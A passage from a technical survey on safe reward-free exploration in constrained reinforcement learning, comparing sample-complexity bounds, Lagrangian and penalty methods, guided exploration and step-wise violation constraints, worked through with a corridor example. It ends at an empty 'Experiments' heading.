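Huang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that safe exploration incurs nearly no additional sample complexity. In the abstract, they specify that their bounds match those of unconstrained algorithms up to constant factors. The margins count as constants because they do not depend on ε or on the size of the environment. With every margin at 0.1, the leading term of the tabular bound grows 10,000-fold when both phases have a limit, and 100-fold when only exploration does. Halving ε takes about four times as many episodes with or without a limit, and doubling the number of states also has the same effect in both cases.

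In this sense the claim is correct, but the constants are large where safety matters most, because the margin Δ cannot exceed the limit τ, so a strict limit means a small margin. The corridor's limit of 0.05 gives a factor of 1/Δ² = 400 for exploration, and a later constraint with the same margin multiplies this by another 400. At τ = 0.01, the factor for exploration alone is at least 10,000, even if some policy is perfectly safe.

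All of these figures come from upper bounds, and a better algorithm or proof might lower them. However, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that part of the increase is unavoidable. The paper studies agents with a known reward that must return an ε-optimal policy. If this policy may not violate the constraint at all, any algorithm needs on the order of HSA/(ε²Δ²) episodes in the worst case, on the scale used here, even if it can sample any state and action at will. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the factor 1/Δ² disappears and the required number of episodes is the same as without a constraint.

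A reward-free agent has a harder problem, so the minimum applies to it too. A strict constraint on the final policy therefore accounts for a factor of 100 in the 10,000-fold increase, and no method of exploration can avoid that factor. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the minimum, but their agent may violate the limit while it learns, so their result does not establish how large an increase safe exploration requires.

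The remaining factor of 100 comes from keeping exploration safe, and this part of the bound looks loose. The limit of 0.05 halves the rate at which the agent can attempt the crossing, which should double the number of episodes, not multiply it by 400. The proof uses only the concavity of U, which guarantees that a mixture has at least γ times the uncertainty of π¹. Tabular-SWEET's U is a square root, so the mixture has at least √γ times that uncertainty. Since U shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the number of episodes should grow by a factor of about 1/γ instead of 1/γ². A proof that used this would probably replace the factor 1/Δ² for exploration with something close to 1/Δ when ε is small, which would be 10 instead of 100 in the example.

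### Successors from 2026

Two papers from October 2026 address related problems, but neither improves on SWEET's dependence on the margins. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, identify Huang and colleagues' work as the only earlier study of low-rank CMDPs. Zhou and Zhang's agent is given a reward but no baseline policy. It too takes random actions to learn the features, but takes fewer over time.

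Zhou and colleagues bound the total violation over K rounds of learning. When they count the random actions, their main algorithm's bound grows like K^(3/4), so the average violation per round falls slowly towards zero. In this total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it. For a stricter total that doesn't allow such offsetting, the bound grows like K^(7/8). Neither bound guarantees that any individual episode stays within the limit, as the paper points out. Low-rank-SWEET keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit, but this adds a factor of 1/κ² to the number of episodes it needs.

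*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* is closer to SWEET. Its method, PF-CSTRL, explores before the preferences over several objectives are known. It needs no unprotected first phase if the agent starts with a safe policy. The agent observes the rewards for all of these objectives as it explores, so the later task must be a trade-off between them, not an arbitrary new reward. But the agent does not need to know the cost function, because it estimates costs from those it observes while exploring.

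PF-CSTRL also puts into practice the mixing that SWEET uses only in its proof. Before each episode, the agent computes a candidate policy that seeks out the least-known actions and satisfies the constraint under the most favourable assumptions the data allow. It then works out the highest cost C⁺ that this candidate could plausibly have. If C⁺ exceeds τ, the agent runs the baseline for the whole episode with probability

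ψ = (C⁺ − τ)/(C⁺ − C(π⁰)),

and the candidate otherwise. This choice makes the expected cost equal to τ if the candidate is as costly as feared, and lower if it is not. Finding the candidate is a convex optimisation problem, which avoids the computational difficulty in SWEET.

In the corridor with H = 10, the agent must at first allow for a cost of 1 at every step, so C⁺ starts at 10. At that value, it runs the candidate in one episode out of 200. If the candidate always attempts the crossing, C⁺ falls towards 0.1 as the agent collects data, and the share of episodes that use the candidate rises towards one half. The coverage and the eventual rate of falls are the same as with SWEET.

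PF-CSTRL has a weaker bound, needing on the order of H⁶S⁴A/(κ⁴ε²) exploration episodes on SWEET's scale to reach accuracy ε. At κ = 0.1, the factor 1/κ⁴ is again 10,000, and the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of states instead of the second. The quality of the baseline also matters more, because PF-CSTRL's leading term depends on the slack of the policy the agent knows, while Tabular-SWEET's depends on the margin of the safest policy in the environment. Halving the known policy's slack multiplies the number of episodes by 16.

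Both methods assume that the agent knows how far its baseline stays below the limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* includes an extension for an agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost. The agent runs this policy repeatedly and averages the observed costs until the gap to the limit is clearly larger than the statistical error. No episode violates the limit during this phase, but the agent learns nothing about the rest of the environment. For the corridor's baseline, the phase takes about 180,000 episodes times a logarithmic factor.

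## Enforcing the limit with a learned penalty

SWEET needs a baseline policy and a cost function that the agent knows in advance. An agent that has neither can use the Lagrangian method, a standard way to train neural-network policies in a CMDP. The agent multiplies its excess cost by a weight, subtracts this penalty from its exploration objective, and adjusts the weight according to the costs it measures. Nothing keeps the agent within the limit while the weight is still wrong, so the method aims for a safe policy only at the end of training.

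### Finding the right weight

Let f(π) be the exploration objective, for example the entropy of the states that policy π visits, and let C(π) again be the policy's expected total cost per episode. The agent looks for the policy and the weight ω that solve

min_{ω≥0} max_π [ f(π) − ω·(C(π) − τ) ].

If a policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − τ is positive, and a large enough ω makes the violation unprofitable. If the policy stays below the limit, a large ω only makes the agent more timid than it has to be. The agent therefore alternates between two updates. It improves its policy for the current weight, and after measuring an average cost Ĉ over a batch of episodes it sets

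ω ← max{0, ω + λ·(Ĉ − τ)}.

The step size λ determines how fast the weight changes. Unlike a fixed penalty, this weight keeps growing while the measured cost is above τ.

In the corridor, suppose that the agent attempts the crossing in a share x of its episodes, at an expected cost of 0.1x. Suppose also that exploration is worth x − x²/2, so that each further attempt adds less than the one before. The best share for a given weight is then 1 − 0.1ω. With τ = 0.05, λ = 50 and a starting weight of 0, the first three updates are:

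| Round | Weight ω | Share of episodes with a crossing | Cost | Excess over τ | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 4.375 |

The weight approaches 5, at which the agent crosses in exactly half of its episodes, but every round on the way exceeds the limit. This happens whenever the weight starts too low, because only excess cost can raise it. Summing the updates shows that the total excess over all rounds equals the final weight divided by λ, here 5/50 = 0.1. With 20 episodes per round, that is two more falls than the limit allows.

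A larger step size reduces this excess but can make the weight overshoot. With λ = 200, the first update raises the weight from 0 to 10, and the agent stops crossing. The next update returns the weight to 0, and the agent crosses every time. The cost then averages 0.05 over many rounds but is 0.1 in half of them. If exploration value rose linearly with x, the agent would swing like this at any step size, because its best response to almost every weight would be to cross always or never. Entropy is concave, so crossing only some of the time can be the best response.

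A designer could also start with a weight that is too high, so that the cost approaches the limit from below. This requires some idea of the right weight, and it helps little in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent does not yet know which actions incur a cost.

Random variation in the measured cost also disturbs the weight. If a policy is exactly at the corridor's limit, 36 per cent of batches of 20 episodes contain no falls. Each of these batches lowers the weight as if the agent had been too cautious.

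### Constrained Entropy Maximization

*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) applies the Lagrangian method to exploration without a reward. The algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization, maximises the entropy of the agent's average state distribution over an episode of H steps, subject to a limit on the episode's expected total cost. The agent does not know the cost function but observes a cost after every step.

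Counting visits does not work when states are continuous, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. CEM therefore estimates entropy from the distances between visited states. Suppose the agent has recorded N states, and let V_i be the volume of the smallest ball around state i that contains its k nearest neighbours. The density near state i is roughly k/(N·V_i). CEM estimates the entropy by averaging −log(density) over all recorded states and adding a correction that depends only on k. States far apart have large balls and low densities, so the estimate rises as the visited states spread out.

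Doubling all distances adds about 1.4 to the entropy if states have two dimensions and about 25 if they have 36, so entropy values from different environments are not comparable. The estimate also treats every dimension as equally worth exploring, which may not suit the later task.

To improve its policy, the agent must estimate the entropy of policies it has not yet run. It does this by reusing the states it has just recorded, giving more weight to those that the new policy would visit more often. This works only while the two policies are similar, so CEM stops changing the policy once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old state distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, exceeds a threshold δ. This restriction, called a trust region, keeps the estimates reliable but does not prevent violations.

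CEM computes costs in two ways. The weight update uses the undiscounted total cost of the recorded episodes, because the limit applies to that total. A battery, for example, has a fixed capacity, and energy used late in a journey drains it as much as energy used early. The policy update discounts future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the total would vary so much over long episodes that it would make learning unstable.

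Yang and Spaan justify this mixture by proving that replacing the excess cost in the policy update with any strictly increasing function of it rescales the weight but leaves the solution unchanged. Discounted cost is approximately such a function if the episode is much longer than 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, and costs are spread evenly over it. This approximation is doubtful for episodes of 300 steps and fails for a cost that occurs once and ends the episode, such as falling into the pit. Discounting also weakens the link between an action and its distant effects, since a cost 300 steps later counts for only 5 per cent of its undiscounted value.

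### What the convergence result promises

Let ε be the amount by which each policy update falls short of the best policy for the current weight, and let μ measure the curvature of the penalised objective as a function of the state distribution. Yang and Spaan show that if λ is at most μ, the weight ends up within a constant times √(ε/μ) of an optimal weight. The weight can therefore end up further from optimal when the policy updates are worse or the objective is flatter.

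The result does not bound violations before convergence. It also does not guarantee that the final policy meets the limit, because a weight slightly below the right value produces a policy slightly above the limit. It takes ε as given, but training a neural network may leave a large ε, and there is no way to check this from the result. The entropy objective may also not be curved enough, in which case Yang and Spaan suggest adding a term to increase its curvature.

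*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) classifies CEM as a heuristic without global convergence guarantees, even for environments with finitely many states.

### CEM's experiments

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds each. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes the same experiments and lists their settings.

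| Environment | State dimensions | What incurs a cost | Steps H | Limit τ per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | Entering a hazard in the centre of the map | 1,200 | 10 |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far to the left | 400 | 0.5 |
| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of a permitted region | 300 | 5 |
| PointGoal | 36 | Driving a simple robot into hazards | 500 | 25 |
| CarButton | 56 | Touching the wrong button, moving obstacles or hazards | 500 | 25 |

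The experiments compared CEM with three other algorithms. MEPOL maximises state entropy without a safety limit. SAC-λ-RF has a learned safety weight like CEM's, but it maximises the randomness of the agent's actions instead of the spread of its states. SAC-λ-IR adds a reward for states far from their nearest neighbours.

MEPOL explored strongly in all five environments, but it broke the limits and spent time in the unsafe areas. Both SAC-λ versions ended with safe policies. They raised state entropy substantially in MountainCar and CartPole, but not in BasicNav, PointGoal or CarButton. They also left much of the safe area unvisited in BasicNav and CartPole. SAC-λ-IR generally explored more than SAC-λ-RF. Only CEM ended with both strong exploration and a cost within the limit.

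SAC-λ-RF explores weakly because random actions tend to cancel out, so an agent can act very randomly and still stay near where it started. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) also argues against maximising the randomness of actions for teams of cooperating agents under strict safety requirements, and proposes rewarding novel observations instead.

CEM succeeded by the end of training, but some versions tested in BasicNav probably exceeded the cost limit of 10 more than twentyfold early on. Yang varied CEM's parameters and plotted each version's average cost on axes that extend to between 250 and 400, and axes normally fit the data. Yang also reports that a small δ makes the agent very slow to become safe, which means more episodes above the limit.

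The size of the weight updates is consistent with this. In BasicNav, λ is 0.001, so an average cost of 300 raises the weight by 0.29 in one round. A round with no cost lowers it by 0.01, so it would take 29 such rounds to undo that increase. A large early violation can therefore leave the agent overcautious for a long time.

Even an agent that met the limit from the start could do much harm in total. PointGoal has 500 rounds of 20 episodes, or 10,000 episodes, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode permits 250,000 in all.

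Unlike the reward-free methods of Jin and colleagues or Huang and colleagues, CEM also discards its recorded steps after each update and outputs a policy. There is no guarantee that data collected with this policy would suffice to plan for every later reward. Yang notes that a policy with maximum state entropy may still miss some transitions, because it need not try every action in the states it visits.

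### A fixed penalty instead of a learned weight

Wolf and colleagues avoid the swings of a learned weight by fixing the penalty in advance and making it grow with the square of the excess. Their method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), maximises

entropy − β·(max{0, excess cost})².

The entropy is over state-action pairs, so it also encourages the agent to try different actions. The penalty for each further violation grows with the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, and it falls to zero once the policy is within the limit.

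In the corridor example, the agent attempts the crossing in 67 per cent of episodes with β = 100, 52 per cent with β = 1,000, and 50.2 per cent with β = 10,000. A fixed β leaves a small violation that shrinks as β grows, but a larger β also slows learning. In the grid-world experiment, convergence took about 2,200 rounds of training with β = 0.005 and 10,000 with β = 100.

The theory covers environments with finitely many states and assumes that some safe policy exists, though the agent does not have to know it. Under further technical conditions, the last policy's expected entropy is within ε of the best possible, and its expected excess cost is at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, or a million at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A guarantee for the last policy is stronger than one for the average over all rounds, but like CEM's convergence result, it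 does not limit costs during training.

Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with PDPG, a method with a learned weight that they tuned for the comparison. They measured how many policies from late in training came within 0.01 of meeting the limit. In the grid world, this was 92 per cent for PGP and 51 per cent for PDPG, over ten seeds. In a cart-pole task with continuous states, which the theory does not cover, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent over five seeds. PDPG's figures are close to the 50 per cent that would be expected if its weight swung around the right value. In the cart-pole task, 86 per cent of PGP's late policies kept the pole swung up for more than 60 steps, against 42 per cent of PDPG's, so PGP did not gain its stability by staying still.

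A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point is therefore more likely to get a safe policy from PGP, though early policies may break the limit with either method.

### Learning in a safe place and guiding a student

If violations during training are unavoidable, one option is to let them happen where they do no harm. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) introduces SaGui, short for safe guide, a framework that trains an exploration policy, the guide, in a simulator or laboratory. The guide observes costs but no task reward. Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, learns it in the real environment under the guide's supervision.

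*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses a harmless training environment even more deliberately. Its unsupervised pretraining produces examples of violations on purpose, as data for a later safe learner.

The guide's safety carries over to the real task under three assumptions.

- The agent can take the same actions in both environments.
- The guide's cost limit is no higher than the real one.
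- A mapping translates real states into training states without losing information about safety. If two real states translate into the same training state, every action must lead to the same expected future cost in both.

The guide's expected cost is then the same in both environments, so a guide that meets the limit in its own environment also meets the limit in the real one. In the experiments, the mapping only removes the goal's location, which the guide does not need in order to avoid hazards.

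Yang and colleagues require the third assumption to hold for every policy, but the proof needs it only for policies that ignore the goal, such as the guide. The assumption fails for a policy that drives towards the goal, because the goal's location then affects which hazards the robot meets.

The main practical difficulty is the simulator's accuracy. Suppose a simulated corridor gives the crossing a failure probability of 0.05, while the true probability is 0.1. A guide that crosses in every episode meets a limit of 0.05 in the simulator but fails at twice that rate in reality. Yang acknowledges in the thesis that simulators this accurate mostly do not exist, and suggests training guides across many different environments. The theorem also covers only the guide. Two other mechanisms are meant to keep the student safe, and the evidence for them is experimental.

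The student learns to imitate the guide from an extra reward, β·log(p), where p is the probability that the guide would choose the student's action. The weight β is the student's own learned safety weight, not PGP's fixed penalty. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. The second action loses 3.9 more reward than the first at β = 1, but only 0.39 more at β = 0.1. When the student's costs are too high, β rises and the student follows the guide more closely. It falls once the student becomes safe, and the task reward then dominates.

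With the recovery mechanism, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step until the episode ends. This suits limits that permit several unsafe steps. It would not help in the corridor, where the first unsafe step is the fall.

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three simulated navigation tasks, with ten seeds each and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The easiest had one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 5. The next had four hazards, four vases and a limit of 8. The hardest had eight hazards and one vase, all placed differently in each episode, and a limit of 25. They trained the guide with SAC-λ and a reward for the distance moved at each step.

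With the recovery mechanism, SaGui kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all three tasks. The only other method to do so was EGPO, which relies on an expert that already knows the task. Two standard methods that learned from scratch, SAC-λ and CPO, exceeded the limit early in training and never became safe in the hardest task. Starting them from a policy pretrained for exploration did not make training safer, because the student had to adapt that policy to a new reward and nothing kept it close to the policy's safe behaviour as it adapted.

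Other tests removed one part of SaGui at a time in the easiest task. A student that collected all of its own data, without the guide intervening, broke the limit early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. Handing over control on a fixed schedule, instead of after an unsafe step, did not keep costs within the limit in the two harder tasks.

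Yang and colleagues leave the guide's own training out of these comparisons. They argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the resources used to train it are spread across them. That applies to computing time and data, but the violations during the guide's training are harmless only if they happen in an environment where they can do no harm.

### How the guide's coverage affects later tasks

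A guide that hardly moves is easy to keep safe but may teach the student little. Yang and Spaan tested this by training students in PointGoal and CarButton with three guides and comparing the students with an agent that learned from scratch.

| Guide | Exploration before the task | Safety during the task | Reward in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | Wide, including unsafe areas | No clear improvement over learning from scratch | Rose quickly |
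| SAC-λ-RF | Narrow and very cautious | Safe throughout | Worse than learning from scratch |
| CEM | Wide within safe areas | Safe throughout | Rose quickly |

The student therefore performed worse with the overcautious guide than with no guide. Both of SaGui's mechanisms can explain this. Imitation penalises the student for movements that the guide rarely makes, and after an unsafe step the guide takes over and may stay where it is for the rest of the episode. In the corridor, a guide that never leaves cells 1 to 3 is safe, but it would keep steering the student away from a reward in cell 6.

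The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of coverage. Yang and Spaan switched off the recovery mechanism for the MEPOL guide because an unsafe guide could not rescue the student, and this partly explains why its student was no safer. The test also covers only two environments. Yang and colleagues provide separate support by comparing two safe guides on their easiest navigation task. The guide trained to move further explored a larger area, and its student needed fewer steps to find a good policy.

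These results give designers a reason to have the guide explore as widely as the limit allows, even if they care only about safety and performance in the later task. The results do not show how well a guide works when the task is in a region it never visited.

### Safe skills without a simulator

Unsupervised skill discovery also prepares an agent for unknown tasks. The agent learns different behaviours, called skills, rather than a single exploration policy, and can later choose among them. Several papers try to make these skills safe by changing the training reward. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a large pretrained model to score behaviour, and lowers the reward for flips that could damage a robot or for entering restricted areas. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) steers the agent with human preferences and tests it in rooms with hazards. *Divide, Discover,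 Deploy* (2025) adds a reward for a safe style of movement and trains a four-legged robot's skills entirely in simulation before using them on the real robot.

Changing the reward does not by itself impose a limit τ. But human preferences have one advantage over a cost function, because people can mark down a harm that nobody specified if it is visible in the behaviour they compare.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, use learned weights on a real four-legged robot. Their method, URSA, also rewards the robot for moving forward, so it is not reward-free. The designer defines a set of safe states, here those with an upright posture, and a cost function that is positive only outside that set. A neural network sets a safety weight from 0 to 1 for each state and skill. At 1, the agent ignores the task and the skill and acts only to reduce its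 cost. URSA stores a behaviour as a new skill only if it occurred in a safe state.

The robot learned from five hours of data on the real hardware, without a simulator. In simulated tests, URSA's skills covered a range of average joint angles four times as wide as those of two comparison methods. The safety weight and the filter for new skills could work the same way without the forward reward, since neither refers to the task. But the weight has to learn from unsafe states that the robot enters, and the designer's definition of safety leaves out other hazards. For example, a person had to bring the robot back when it walked out of its training area.

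## Limits that apply at every step, with no safe policy given

A limit on average cost allows serious harm if it is rare enough. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, set a limit for every state the agent enters. Their agent starts without a baseline policy, transition probabilities or a cost function. It learns about costs only from a noisy reading each time it enters a state, so it cannot avoid all violations. Their method bounds the total violation, and the average violation per step falls towards zero as exploration continues.

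### Why low-cost steps cannot offset a violation

Each state s has a fixed cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and here the limit τ applies to a single state. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds τ. The step-wise violation over K episodes is

C(K) = Σ_k Σ_h max{0, c(s_h^k) − τ},

where s_h^k is the state at step h of episode k. A state below the limit adds zero to this sum, never a negative number, so it cannot make up for a state above the limit.

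Suppose an episode has ten steps and τ = 0.5. If every state has a cost of 0.5, the total cost is 5 and the violation is 0. If nine states have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1, the total cost is 1 but the violation is 0.5. A limit of 0.5 on the average cost per step would allow both episodes.

Costs can also offset each other between episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives the example of costs that alternate between −1 and +1 from one episode to the next, with a limit of 0. Over 100 episodes the excess adds up to zero, although the agent breaks the limit in half of them. Xiong and colleagues note that some CMDP algorithms count only the positive excess of each episode. This stops one episode from offsetting another, but steps within an episode can still offset each other.

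The rest of this section uses τ = 0.5, so each fall in the corridor adds 0.5 to the violation. A successful crossing adds nothing, because the measure depends only on the states the agent entered, not the risk it took.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Avoiding unsafe states requires looking ahead. A car heading for an obstacle too fast to stop has not yet hit anything, but it no longer has a safe option. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action might lead, immediately or later, to an unsafe state.

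An agent that knew the environment could find these states by working backwards from the last step. Let Δ_h(s,a) be the set of all states that action a in state s at step h can lead to, however small the probability. At the last step, the set U_H contains just the unsafe states. For each earlier step,

U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ {s : for every action a, Δ_h(s,a) contains a state in U_{h+1}}.

An action a is safe in state s at step h if Δ_h(s,a) contains no state in U_{h+1}. A policy that takes only safe actions never enters an unsafe state if the starting state is not in U_1. A safe policy exists exactly when this condition on the starting state holds, so the method has to assume it. Unlike SWEET, the method does not need to be given a safe policy.

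For the corridor with H = 10, U_10 contains only the pit. Moving right from cell 3 at step 9 is unsafe because it may lead to the pit. Moving left is safe, so cell 3 is not potentially unsafe, and the set stays the same at earlier steps.

Suppose instead that the floor of cell 3 slopes, so that an agent moving left also slides into the pit once in a hundred attempts. Cell 3 then has no safe action and joins the set at step 9. Moving right from cell 2 becomes unsafe at step 8 and earlier, although cell 3 itself has no cost. At step 9 the agent may still move from cell 2 to cell 3, because the computation does not include anything after the end of the episode. This is harmless if the environment resets, but a robot that has to continue from cell 3 would be in danger.

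The computation does not account for how likely a transition is, so a crossing that fails once in a million attempts counts as just as unsafe as one that fails once in ten. This rules out mixing risky and safe policies, which SWEET relies on.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies the same look-ahead problem for agents with a reward, where an action that is safe now may cause unsafe states later. Its agent knows in advance which transitions are possible, whereas Xiong's has to discover the sets Δ_h(s,a). According to Wei and colleagues, such advance knowledge is what allows an agent to stay safe throughout learning with high probability.

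### SRF-UCRL: safe until observed otherwise

Xiong and colleagues first developed SUCBVI, an algorithm for agents with a reward. It estimates from data which states are unsafe and which actions are safe, then picks the action with the highest optimistic value among those it estimates to be safe. Their reward-free algorithm, SRF-UCRL, handles safety the same way but replaces the reward with a measure of uncertainty based on the one in RF-UCRL.

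Both algorithms are optimistic about safety in two ways. All transition sets start empty, and the agent adds a next state to Δ_h(s,a) only after it has observed that transition. The agent also subtracts a confidence term from its average cost reading ĉ(s), which gives the estimate

c̄(s) = ĉ(s) − √(2·log(SK/δ)/n),

where n is the number of times it has entered the state. It classes the state as unsafe only if c̄(s) exceeds τ.

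With high probability, the agent never classes a safe state as unsafe and never lists an impossible transition, so it never rules out a truly safe action. The best safe policy therefore remains among its options, and the agent doesn't mistakenly exclude any safely reachable part of the environment from exploration. But it has to enter unsafe states to find out that they are unsafe.

The uncertainty of an action that the agent believes safe is

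W_h(s,a) = min{ H, 2H·√(2γ/n) + SHγ/n + Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a)·max_b W_{h+1}(s′,b) },

where n now counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and γ grows with the number of states and only logarithmically with n. RF-UCRL's formula has the same structure, with two differences. The maximum over b includes only actions that the agent believes safe, so uncertainty that it could reach only by an unsafe route does not attract it. The term SHγ/n is also new, and allows for transitions the agent has not yet seen.

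If an action leads to some state with probability p, the chance of not seeing that state in n attempts is (1−p)ⁿ. In an environment with seven states, an agent using δ = 0.005 that has tried an action 1,000 times should have seen every next state whose probability is above about 0.7 per cent. Rarer states may be missing from its transition sets, and any of them could be unsafe. The combined probability of the missing states shrinks in proportion to S/n, and an unexpected transition can affect up to H steps, which explains the factor SH/n.

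Each episode of exploration has four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the transitions and cost readings.
2. It adds newly observed next states to the transition sets and updates its cost estimates.
3. It recomputes the potentially unsafe states and the safe actions, working backwards from the last step.
4. It recomputes W. The next policy takes the action with the largest W among those the agent believes safe in each state. If a state has no such action, the agent ignores safety there and takes the action with the largest W of all.

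Exploration ends when W, evaluated at the starting state and the action the policy takes there, has fallen to ε/2. The paper's pseudo-code reverses this condition, but the text and the proof both have it as given here. The agent then passes its estimated transition probabilities, transition sets and list of unsafe states to the planner. Once the reward is known, the planner uses them to compute the best policy that takes only actions believed safe.

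### Learning about the pit by falling into it

At first the corridor agent has no record of the pit, so it treats the crossing as safe. It first falls after ten crossings on average. It keeps crossing after that, because one noisy reading is not enough to class the pit as unsafe.

Suppose the exploration lasts 10,000 episodes, with δ = 0.005. If the readings average 1, which is the pit's true cost, the estimate c̄ rises above 0.5 only after about 132 falls, or 1,320 crossings. If the noise is unfavourable, it may take up to 8·log(SK/δ)/(c−τ)² falls, here about 527. Both numbers grow logarithmically with the number of episodes, so at 100 million episodes the first is still only about 205.

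If the readings were exact and the designer dropped the confidence term, a single fall would identify the pit. However, the agent keeps a separate transition set for each step of the episode, so a fall at step 3 does not rule out the crossing at step 5. With H = 10, the agent can attempt the crossing at any step from 3 to 9, provided that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Ruling out the crossing at all seven steps takes seven falls, or about 70 crossings. If the designer knows that the corridor behaves the same at every step, sharing one transition set across steps would avoid six of these falls.

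Once the agent has ruled out the crossing, it never falls again. An agent that used the full average limit of 0.05 would fall five million times in 100 million episodes, compared with about 205 for SRF-UCRL. A step-wise limit can therefore lead to far less total harm, even though the agent starts with less knowledge and takes more risk early on.

This reduces coverage, because the agent collects no more data on cells 4 to 6 after the last permitted crossing. The amount it has by then depends on how quickly it detected the danger. With 205 falls at a rate of one in ten, it reached cell 4 about 1,845 times. If half of all crossings had failed, it would have reached cell 4 only about 205 times.

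The missing data do not matter for the task that Xiong and colleagues set, because the later policy must also avoid unsafe states. It can therefore never cross, and cannot collect a reward in cell 6 however well the agent knows the far side. This is why the method aims only for the best safe policy, and why W leaves out actions believed unsafe.

The reasoning holds only if the cost function and the limit stay the same in both phases, which SWEET does not require. If someone using SRF-UCRL later decides to accept a 10 per cent risk of falling, the planner's only data on cells 4 to 6 will be from those early crossings.

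### Bounds on violation and exploration time

With high probability, the total violation during exploration is at most of the order of

S²AH² + √(ST),

where T is the total number of steps. The square root comes from states that the agent has not yet recognised as unsafe. A state that it has entered n times and still considers safe can exceed the limit by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Adding this up over all visits to one state gives a multiple of √n, and sharing T visits among S states gives at most √(ST). Exploring for four times as long therefore doubles this part of the bound, while the average per step halves.

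The other term comes from surprises, in which an action leads to a state that was not in its transition set. After a surprise, the agent may be unable to avoid harm for the rest of the episode, which is at most H steps. Each combination of step, state, action and next state can cause a surprise only once, so there are at most S²AH surprises.

For SUCBVI, Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with T. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the violation is at most of the order of S/g + S²AH². The proof uses only costs and transitions, so the same reasoning should apply to SRF-UCRL. The bound explains why the falls in the corridor stop for good. States only slightly above the limit are harder to recognise. A state with a cost of 0.6 could take up to 25 times as many visits as the pit. Each visit counts for a fifth as much, so the total violation could be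 five times as high.

The main bound is of little use as a safety budget for a small environment. In the corridor, S²AH² alone is 9,800, whereas an agent that attempted the crossing in all 10,000 episodes would have an expected violation of only 500.

The number of exploration episodes is at most of the order of

(H⁴SA/ε² + S²AH²/ε)·(log(1/δ) + S).

The first term is the same as for RF-UCRL in the analysis that Xiong and colleagues follow, and the second is added for safety. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, the second term adds 0.7 per cent. With H = 10 and the same ε, it becomes the larger term only above 1,000 states. Xiong and colleagues believe that Ménard and colleagues' refinement of RF-UCRL would also remove a factor of H here. Safety adds little because the agent may break the limit while it learns and has to understand only the policies it believes are safe.

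For the planning phase, SRF-UCRL guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the planner's policy is within ε of the best safe policy and that its expected violation per episode is at most ε. The proof extends the violation bound to every policy that is safe according to the final sets. Violation can come from states wrongly believed safe or from transitions missing from the sets, and W bounds the contribution of each at ε/2.

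The guarantee allows an expected violation of up to ε per episode. At ε = 0.1, it permits a policy that always crosses the corridor, which has an expected violation of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In practice, the agent would have ruled out the crossing by the time it had run enough episodes for ε = 0.1, but the theorem excludes it only if ε is below 0.05. A designer who cares more about safety than reward therefore has to choose ε based on safety, and halving ε takes about four times as many episodes.

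### Can any agent do better than √(ST)?

Xiong and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for agents that seek reward while they learn. If an algorithm's average shortfall in reward per episode is at most H/24 in every environment, then in some environment its expected violation is at least on the order of √(ST).

The proof uses a tree of choices that ends in about S/2 leaves. One leaf is safe but gives no reward. All the others give a reward, but in one version of the environment they all slightly exceed the limit. In each of the other versions, one of the rewarding leaves is safe. An agent that always chooses the leaf without a reward never violates the limit, but it misses the reward whenever a safe rewarding leaf exists. To find that leaf, the agent has to test the rewarding leaves, and it needs many visits to detect an excess of only order √(S/T).

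A reward-free agent loses nothing by missing rewards during exploration, so the theorem does not cover SRF-UCRL. A later reward could lie in any of the leaves, which suggests that the agent would also have to test them. But it may treat a leaf as safe if the excess is small compared with ε, which could save it many visits. The lower bound therefore does not establish how much violation is unavoidable in reward-free exploration.

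### Experiments

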